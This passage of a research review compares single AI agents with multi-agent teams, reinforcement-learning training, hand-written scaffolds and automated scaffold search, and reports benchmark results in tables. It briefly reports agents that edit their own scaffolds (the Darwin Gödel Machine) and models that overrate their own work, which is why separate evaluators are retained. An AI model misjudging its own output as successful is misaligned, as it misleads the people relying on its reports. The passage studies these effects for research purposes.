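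Records of the runs show why the results differ so much. A question about a merger splits into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three workers can research at the same time. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The centralised team assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third worker did necessary work, and the messages used up part of the budget.

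Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens between the single agent and the teams, but they also report that the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the centralised team. Since the two had almost the same average success rate, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The extra computation makes the losses on PlanCraft more striking, but it may explain part of the gain on Finance Agent.

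Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. This reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. But the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could easily be much lower or higher. The second coefficient is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. WorkBench is a clear exception, since the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems a better guide than the single agent's score.

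The paper estimates that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these numbers measure extra work in the records of the runs. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. In tests with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in application development, where the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept growing.

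### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven open-source multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Human experts read records of 150 runs and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model then labeled 1,642 records using these categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
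| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Actions that don't match the reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

In one case, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read that the app required a phone number but didn't say so, and the supervisor didn't ask, so the login kept failing. Such cases are rare. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3% of the failures. Most of the common kinds, such as repeating steps and checking work badly, also occur in single agents. Finding out how many failures were due to teamwork would require comparing these results with those of a single agent on the same tasks.

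Cemri and colleagues showed that better design helps with the same model. Giving ChatDev's chief executive agent the final say raised the system's success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Without this check, ChatDev could approve a chess program because the code compiled, even though it broke the rules of chess. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of team systems, describes a finer classification called AgentAsk, which covers only errors in passing on information, such as missing data or references whose meaning shifts between agents.

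### Teams against one agent with the same budget

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win at equal cost. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the messages that team members write on the basis of C, and Y the correct answer. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reader of C therefore does at least as well as a perfect reader of M. Real models are not perfect readers, however, and a good summary can make information easier to use. The argument also doesn't apply when workers find new information that the single agent never sees.

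Their experiments used questions that require linking several facts, without tools. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens used for reasoning before the answer. The sequential team here is a planner followed by workers who each handle one step and a final agent that combines the results. These are averages over four models and two benchmarks:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
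|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams did better than the single agent only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, debate almost matched the single agent, although the single agent typically used far less of its budget. In a separate test, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text the model had to read. When they replaced 70% of it with random tokens, the sequential team did better than the single agent, which suggests that teams can help when one model struggles to separate relevant from misleading text. When they added irrelevant sentences, the team did not overtake the single agent.

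For debate, the natural comparison is a majority vote among independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers cost as many tokens as one debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and read each other's latest answers, the number is

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r,

where r is the share of a single call's tokens that belong to the answer instead of the prompt. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, a debate costs as much as 23 separate answers. Comparing it with one answer therefore greatly flatters the debate.

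The paper summarizes work by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, and a five-agent debate was correct 71.5% of the time. A simple vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating scored 74.7%, so the discussion used extra compute and lowered the score.

Other experiments also found no clear advantage for debate over simpler methods. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that debate did worse on GSM8K than a vote among the same number of responses. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but had no clear advantage over a vote among nine answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with agents that revised their own answers alone. On hard MMLU questions, revising alone worked as well as debate or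 better for all three models, so the benefit came from having another attempt.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine studies. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models that could take several samples or had a matched budget. In 123 cases a team beat a single model's one attempt, but in 53 of these the team had no advantage once the single model was given several attempts. The nine studies are not a representative sample, since six of them were designed to audit claims about teams. The analysis includes only the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench results from Kim and colleagues, so it leaves out the large gain on financial research.

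In one of the paper's experiments, a team of agents did much worse than a single agent on puzzles whose clues would all fit in one context window. Each of the five agents received only some of the clues to a puzzle with four possible answers. After debating, they got 18.2% right, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used about 23,600 tokens. One copy of the same model, given all the clues, got 92.5% right with 777 tokens. Every agent shared all of its private clues in only 6% of the puzzles. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and stronger models may share information better.

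Most of these experiments involve fewer than ten agents, so they can't establish how well the much larger teams used in mathematics and biology in 2026 work. A proof or discovery from a large team shows what the model, scaffold and budget can achieve together, but not whether communication between the agents helped. To test that, researchers would have to compare the team with one long run and with many agents working separately, all on the same budget. Separate attempts should compete well with a team in mathematics when a computer can check the proofs, because only one attempt has to succeed. In biology, confirming a result often takes a laboratory experiment, so having agents review each other's candidates could be more useful there, provided they can tell which candidates are good.

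## How training and automatic search replace hand-written scaffolds

People wrote most of the prompts, loops and team structures described so far by hand, but some of that work is now automatic. Training can teach a model to do unprompted what once required a scaffold, and coding agents can write and test new scaffolds. The evidence for training is stronger. Automatically written scaffolds often beat simple ones, but many work well only on the tasks, or with the model, used to develop them.

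### Training models to reason and use tools

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reason step by step without being asked because their developers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. OpenAI has published few details about o1. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
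2. A program checks each final answer and gives the solution a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution gets an advantage, A = (r − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
4. Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those in solutions with a negative advantage less probable, within limits on how much can change at once.

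For example, if two of eight solutions are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

If solutions that include a check are right more often, training that rewards correct answers makes checks more common, so nobody has to write an example that shows the model how to check a calculation. DeepSeek reported that a version of its model trained only in this way improved from 15.6% to more than 70% on the 2024 AIME.

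The same method works on whole agent runs. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied it to 5,543 recorded attempts at fixing bugs. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if it solves the task, and every token the model wrote during the attempt, including its tool calls, gets the same advantage. A pointless search in a successful run therefore becomes more likely too, and only comparing many runs separates useful steps from useless ones.

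### OpenAI's training and METR's scaffolds

In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compared how much training and scaffolding had each improved GPT-4. Its basic scaffold gave the model a short prompt and let it run Python and command-line programs. METR tested the model on 195 tasks, such as building a small web server or answering questions from the GAIA benchmark.

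| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Basic | 5% (± 2) |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 release | METR's most elaborate | 38% (± 6) |

The elaborate scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At each step it also had the model propose eight actions and took the one a reward model rated highest. METR had trained that reward model on 8,947 human ratings, so even the last gain came partly from training.

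OpenAI's post-training added 2.1 to the log-odds, while METR's work added 0.4, which was not statistically significant. The post-training gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the elaborate scaffold. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic loop with the same model, so a scaffold can easily lower a score.

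METR lists several reasons why the gap might be misleading. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, and more effort would probably have raised the 5%. It also included some kinds of task only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at them, which may exaggerate the differences. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and it left out some obvious techniques. METR tried the elaborate scaffold only on the released model, so the experiment can't show how much the scaffold would have helped the pretrained one.

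### A minimal loop that scores 97%

Mini-SWE-agent drops the file viewer and edit command that helped GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent. It is a ReAct loop of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model only a command line, so the model has to find and edit code with standard programs such as `grep` and `sed`. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare models and say they don't tune it for higher scores.

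Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has used mini-SWE-agent to run more than 80 models on SWE-bench Verified. These are the scores of successive releases from two developers:

| Anthropic | Score | OpenAI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | GPT-5 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | GPT-5.2 | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | GPT-5.4 | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% |
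| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | | |

The scaffold hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the models. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 accepts structured tool calls, and the maintainers warn against comparing the two directly. Some of the improvement may come from models having memorized the published fixes, and the faulty tasks that OpenAI found make scores above about 84% especially hard to interpret. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

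A 97% score also leaves little room for a better scaffold to raise it. Slightly older models had more room, but they scored lower in their makers' own scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. Both scaffolds were about four times as fast as mini-SWE-agent, and they also cost less. Claude Code cost $0.67 per task against $1.92 for mini-SWE-agent, and Codex cost $0.65 against $1.36.

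### Scaffold parts that newer models no longer need

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats removing scaffolding as a normal part of designing it. A scaffold contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and these go out of date as models improve.

The best-documented case concerns long programming jobs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold clear the window and start a new session, using saved files to carry information over. According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a summary of Anthropic's work, the problem was milder in Claude Opus 4.5, so one continuous session with compaction was enough. The scaffold still divided the work into short stages. Anthropic removed these stages with Opus 4.6, which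 could keep a long build coherent without them.

The separate evaluator was the one part of the scaffold that remained. The Harness Guide, another summary of the same work, lists it as still valuable with Opus 4.6 because the model continued to overrate its own work, as models did in the experiments on self-correction.

Other companies have also simplified or rebuilt their scaffolds. *The harness is the car* reports that Vercel removed 80% of its agent's tools, and that Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, rebuilt its framework four times. Manus attributed each rebuild to finding a better way to manage context, so the rebuilds may reflect what its engineers learned as much as improvements in the models. None of these accounts is a controlled comparison, and companies are more likely to write about removals that worked.

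*JoMoHa* (2026) examines how an old scaffold can hinder a newer model. It ran one fixed scaffold with versions of a model from different stages of training. In one ALFWorld game, the later model finished in 14 turns without the scaffold but hit the 50-turn limit with it. The game had confirmed that an object was clean, but a programming error kept the scaffold from recording this. In another game, the trained model failed without the scaffold. Developers therefore have to test each removal, since a newer model may no longer need one part of a scaffold but still need another.

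### Models that depend on their training scaffold

Training a model in only one scaffold can also make it depend on that scaffold. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three forms of this dependence. The model may write tool calls in a format that other scaffolds can't parse. It may do worse when a scaffold orders the history differently. It may also fail to plan for itself without signals to reflect or stop, if its training scaffold always provided them.

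A model's dependence on the scaffold it was trained in complicates any test that moves the finished model to a new one. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates the best result a scaffold makes possible from how far the current model falls short of it. Suppose the old scaffold allows a score of 80% and the model scores 75%. A new scaffold allows 90%, but the model isn't used to it and scores 65%. The new scaffold looks worse, although the model might score 85% after training in it. The paper found a real case in which letting a model send several clicks at once initially lowered its score, but after further training it did better than a model that had kept training with the old interface. The paper also found that presenting the same choices differently could make a trained model fail on most tasks.

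Developers can also train the model and adapt the scaffold together. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter model. One teacher model wrote advice on flawed repair strategies, while another revised the tools whenever the same problem recurred across tasks. The combined method scored 9.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than reinforcement learning alone. The gains from the advice lasted after the researchers removed it, but removing the tools lowered scores by up to 7.7 points. This suggests that a model can absorb advice about how to work into its parameters but still needs the tools themselves.

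A failed experiment in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) supports this distinction. Researchers fine-tuned a model on runs from a scaffold with specialised tools, then tested it in an ordinary scaffold without them. The model used up its turns calling the missing tools, and its score on a chemistry task stayed at 12%.

Another response is to train in many scaffolds at once. The developers of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) built a set of small ones with interchangeable parts, because the parts of commercial scaffolds are too entangled to vary one at a time. Le and colleagues tested the general idea by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on runs from four scaffolds. Averaged over those four, two versions of the training raised the score by 0.48 and 0.77 points. In a fifth scaffold that the model had never seen, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. This is weak evidence that gains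 fail to transfer, because there was hardly any gain to transfer, and the model solved under 7% of tasks on average. (The gap between the best and worst training scaffolds was 7.13 points.)

*Harness-S* (2026) had more success. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by its method beat the comparison models in Claude Code and OpenClaw, two scaffolds it had not trained in. The model still scored lower in both than in the scaffold it had trained in.

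Most of these experiments use small models, and leading models seem less dependent on a particular scaffold. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had five leading models improve other agents, working either in their makers' scaffolds or in a shared one called OpenCode. The shared scaffold did better in 11 of 20 comparisons and the makers' own in 9. On one task, however, the two GPT models scored 13 and 18 points higher in Codex, their maker's scaffold. Together with the mini-SWE-agent scores, these results suggest that a model from a leading developer usually works well in an unfamiliar scaffold, though an evaluator who tries only one scaffold may occasionally underestimate a model badly.

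### Searching for scaffolds automatically

A scaffold is a program, so a coding agent can write one, run it, read what went wrong and revise it. In ADAS, an early system of this kind, a model writes new agents as code and builds on the designs it has already found. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own scaffold. The system keeps an archive of working versions, so a later edit can start from any of them, not only the current best. Its developers reported that its SWE-bench score rose from 20% to 50% with the model unchanged.

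*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) gave the search much more information. The system saves the code, scores and full run records of every scaffold it has tried. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, looks through these files, works out why earlier scaffolds failed and writes new scaffolds. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds. On a text classification task, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the coding agent could read the full records, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it also had summaries of the runs.

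The gains were largest in text classification, where the chosen scaffold scored 48.6% on new examples, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-written one. It also used less than a quarter as much context. Almost all of the gain came from two of the three datasets, one on criminal charges and the other on diseases. On the third, which involves chemical reactions, the chosen scaffold scored 2 points lower than the hand-written one.

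In mathematics, the automatic search produced a way of finding similar solved problems to put in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested it on 200 new olympiad-level problems with five models, four of which were not used in the search. It raised all five models' scores, by 4.7 points on average, but a standard keyword search raised them by 3.4.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. The resulting scaffold solved 76.4% of them with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-written scaffold it started from. The difference is one or two tasks, and a search that tries many versions will tend to find one that scores higher on those tasks by luck. Lee and colleagues checked that the code contained no task-specific text, but this can't rule out luck. In *HarnessBridge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tried Meta-Harness on the same benchmark with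 two smaller models. Compared with the benchmark's standard scaffold, it raised Qwen3.5-35B from 30.3% to 31.5% and lowered GLM-4.7-Flash from 19.1% to 14.6%.

HarnessBridge replaces hand-written rules with a small trained model of 0.8 billion parameters. This model determines whether the main model receives each part of the history in full, in shortened form or not at all. It can also reject a command that seems pointless if it can cite evidence from the history. With GPT-5.4 as the main model, the Terminal-Bench score stayed at 53.9% while the input fell from 9.4 million to 1.0 million tokens per task.

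### Search compared with more attempts

A search runs the benchmark many times, so its gains need comparing with other uses of the same computation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. Each method could make five attempts per task. These are averages over three models:

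| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original scaffold, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Scaffold found by search, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |

In the first column, the model had to judge its own attempts. In the second, the benchmark's tests guided the search and picked out a successful attempt. Simple repetition scored higher than the search in both columns. Even when a success on any of five attempts counted, the search reached only 79.0%.

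This comparison slightly understates the value of the search, because five attempts use five times as much compute on every new task, whereas a better scaffold needs no extra compute once it has been found. A small improvement would therefore be worth having if it carried over to new tasks, but Wang and colleagues found that it did so only to a limited extent. The search did help on long games with unfamiliar rules. When it adapted the scaffold to each game, it beat repeated revision with a fixed scaffold by a relative 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on a second set. These games give frequent feedback and leave more room for improvement.

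### A strong model writing for a weaker one

A strong model can also pass on what it has worked out by writing a scaffold for a weaker model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had leading models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what story characters know, believe and want. Each strong model saw 195 labelled examples but not the test questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4 mini's average score from 49% to 91%, and every combination of strong model and coding tool produced a gain.

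Most of the improvement came from taking work away from the weaker model. The scaffolds sorted questions by type, used ordinary code to solve what parts they could, and enforced the answer format. One of the four benchmarks uses stories generated from templates, and there the strong models found rules that settled the answers. Such rules would be of little use on stories written by people. Qian and colleagues attribute the gains on the other three to a real reduction in the reasoning the model has to do. Many of the remaining errors were on the hardest questions, about what one character believes about another's beliefs.

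The 91% is therefore the score of a program that calls GPT-5.4 mini when needed. Such a program is useful for answering many similar questions cheaply, but its score is poor evidence that the smaller model can reason about beliefs in general.

### How well models improve scaffolds

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure this ability directly. Each gives a coding agent a simple scaffold for a fixed model, lets the agent change and test the scaffold within a budget, and scores the final scaffold on tasks the agent hasn't seen.

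In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini as the fixed model. In 105 runs, they found clear gains on tasks that need tools and almost none on tasks that mainly need reasoning. Their best set-up raised the score from 7% to 26% on GAIA and from 38% to 55% on a customer-service benchmark, but only from 60% to 64% on GPQA, and the MATH score fell from 87% to 86%. After the first round of changes, the agents edited prompts more than half the time. They usually found their best version for a tool-use task before the halfway point.

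The improved scaffolds didn't always transfer well to other models or tasks. On other models, one GAIA scaffold added 7 points for GPT-4.1 and 8 for a small Qwen3 model but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 6. The customer-service scaffold transferred better, adding 24 points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test, one change raised the GAIA score by 6 points but lowered the score on simple factual questions by 18, because it added an elaborate checking procedure that those questions didn't need.

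Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, gave nine newer models up to 48 hours each to improve a scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, beside a combination of scaffolds that people had built for each type of task:

| Tasks | Starting scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 44.5% | 46.7% |
| Office work | 38.4% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
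| General | 48.4% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Overall | 29.7% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

Nearly matching human engineers overall is impressive, but the starting scaffold had only a command line. The large gain on search tasks came after GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching the web and reading pages. Huang and colleagues also selected tasks on which earlier scaffolds had made a difference, which makes the gains larger than they would be on a typical set. The scaffold search cost more than $500, while GLM-5.2 reached 43.5% for under $40.

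*HarnessOpt-Bench*, from the same group as *VeRO*, measures the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves:

g = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

Claude Opus 5 did best on average, with a g of 0.63 on questions about office documents, 0.48 on web research and 0.29 on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench figure would correspond to a rise from 24% to about 46%. GPT-5.6 Terra achieved almost nothing on web research or Terminal-Bench. The ability is improving quickly in at least one family of models, with g on the document questions rising from 0.03 to 0.49 over five GPT releases.

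Most of the 111 runs ended with a test score below the best score from the agent's search. Overfitting probably explains some of the drop, though the test tasks may also have been harder. Either way, a developer who relies on the search score will usually overestimate performance.

Neither of the two later benchmarks shows whether a finished scaffold works with another model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* uses one fixed model per task. *Evo-Bench* tried other fixed models but repeated the search for each one, so its gains show only that the search method works with several models. Even a scaffold made for a particular model can lower that model's scores on some tasks. When Qwen3.7-Max wrote a scaffold for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0% to 42.7%, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4% to 46.9%.

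## Scaffold effects measured with the model held fixed

Many of the gains described so far come from people testing scaffolds they built themselves. Other researchers have run the same models in several existing scaffolds, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that changing the scaffold moves a model's score by 30 points or more, while others find that it changes the results about as much as rerunning the same scaffold. The very large gaps mostly involve weak scaffolds, unequal tools or small models. When a capable model runs in well-developed coding scaffolds, its accuracy usually varies by only a few points, although its costs can vary several-fold.

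### What each comparison can measure

The score of model i under scaffold j on run r is

score = μ + mᵢ + sⱼ + (ms)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ.

Here μ is the average over all models and scaffolds, mᵢ is how far model i's average lies above or below μ, and sⱼ is the same for scaffold j. The interaction (ms)ᵢⱼ is the effect specific to pairing model i with scaffold j. The noise eᵢⱼᵣ varies from run to run, mainly because token sampling is random.

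A leaderboard that lists each model under a different scaffold can't separate the effects of the model, the scaffold, their interaction and noise. Running one model once under two scaffolds shows which scaffold did better in those runs, but part of the difference is noise. Repeating the runs shows how much. To learn whether a scaffold is better in general or only suits one model, researchers need to test several models under each of several scaffolds. They also need to run each combination more than once to distinguish the interaction between model and scaffold from noise.

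Scores vary considerably between runs of the same set-up. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. In their own tests on 45 hard tasks, two identical runs typically disagreed on 13% of the tasks. Studies that report the gap between the best and worst scaffolds will therefore find one even if the scaffold makes no difference. With that much noise and one run each, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 6 points on average.

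### Studies that find large gaps

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. For some benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues ran each model in both a scaffold made for that kind of task and their own generalist scaffold. Zhang and colleagues quote later results from the leaderboard for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 percentage points.

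Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data in 2026. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variance in accuracy. Adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

This doesn't quite show that scaffolds matter more than models. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so each scaffold's estimate has to fit only that benchmark, while each model's estimate has to fit all of them. Better models also tend to cost more, so price already accounts for part of a model's contribution. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, every result is also relative to one generalist scaffold, in which the model takes each action by writing Python code.

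Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled grid experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per cell. Their minimal scaffold has no retries, checks or context compression. The improved scaffold compresses the context and retries failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
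|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models changed the score by at most 5. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. Switching scaffolds also reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three scaffolds. But the models' scores are so close that noise could easily reorder them. Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6 leading GPT-5.4 by half a point, or one attempt in 200, in the improved scaffold.

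Starace (2026) registered the hypotheses and methods for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The study tested five models on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each, and compared three scaffolds. One was ReAct, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan and then carry it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

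That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a bug in Anthropic's web tool. If they count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The model didn't cause the crashes, but they may have been more common on questions that need a lot of web reading, in which case excluding them leaves an easier set of questions. The real gap is probably between the two figures.

The largest gaps in a controlled grid come from small models. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three open coding models in six scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

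| Tasks solved out of 100 | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 |

Each model's best and worst scaffolds are 28 to 44 points apart. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers set up AutoCodeRover and Agentless, which both ran without their usual testing stages. Agentless also wrote only one patch per task, although its original version benefits from choosing among several. Among the other four scaffolds, which are all agent loops, the gaps are 41, 9 and 32 points. The researchers ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, but noise can't explain gaps of 41 or 32 points.

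In these results, Qwen3-Coder-Next beats GLM-4.7-Flash by 21 points under OpenHands but loses to it by 29 under SWE-agent, a reversal too large to be luck. In 95% of its failures under SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next got stuck in a loop or ran out of budget.

### Studies that find small gaps

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex give longer time horizons than the simpler scaffolds it normally uses. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with a scaffold called Triframe, using GPT-5. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and several more rate them. METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference is statistically significant.

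This is good evidence against a large advantage for Claude Code and Codex, but it doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equal. METR compared each product with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Both products are also designed mainly for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

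Liu and Han, at Shandong University, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On a set of 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model altered 26%. Each scaffold was best for some models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 single-model comparisons.

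They also found two clear exceptions, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds. The likely cause is how it handles the limit on response length. Claude Code asks the model to continue when a response reaches the limit, but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended at the limit failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs, but the two scaffolds did about equally well on the larger set.

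In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 2 points for one model and 8 for the other. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderately large effect.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 642 tasks from a benchmark they had just repaired, running each model in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Scores differed between scaffolds by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation on individual tasks that none of these factors explained.

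A scaffold can also change a great deal without improving. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks with the same model. According to Liu and Han's summary, the score did not rise significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

| Study | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per cell | Gap in accuracy for one model | Highest cost ÷ lowest for one model |
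|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard | Varies | 50 (coding) | Mostly 1 | 34 to 48 points in the examples above | Up to about 100, at equal accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 (coding) | 2 | 8.5 to 13 points | – |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 139 (GAIA) | 3 | Up to 28 points, or 23 with crashes counted as failures | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 × 6 | 100 (coding) | 1 | 28 to 44 points | 9 to 18 without Agentless (tokens) |
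| METR | 2 models, 2 scaffolds each | METR's own | – | Not significant | – |
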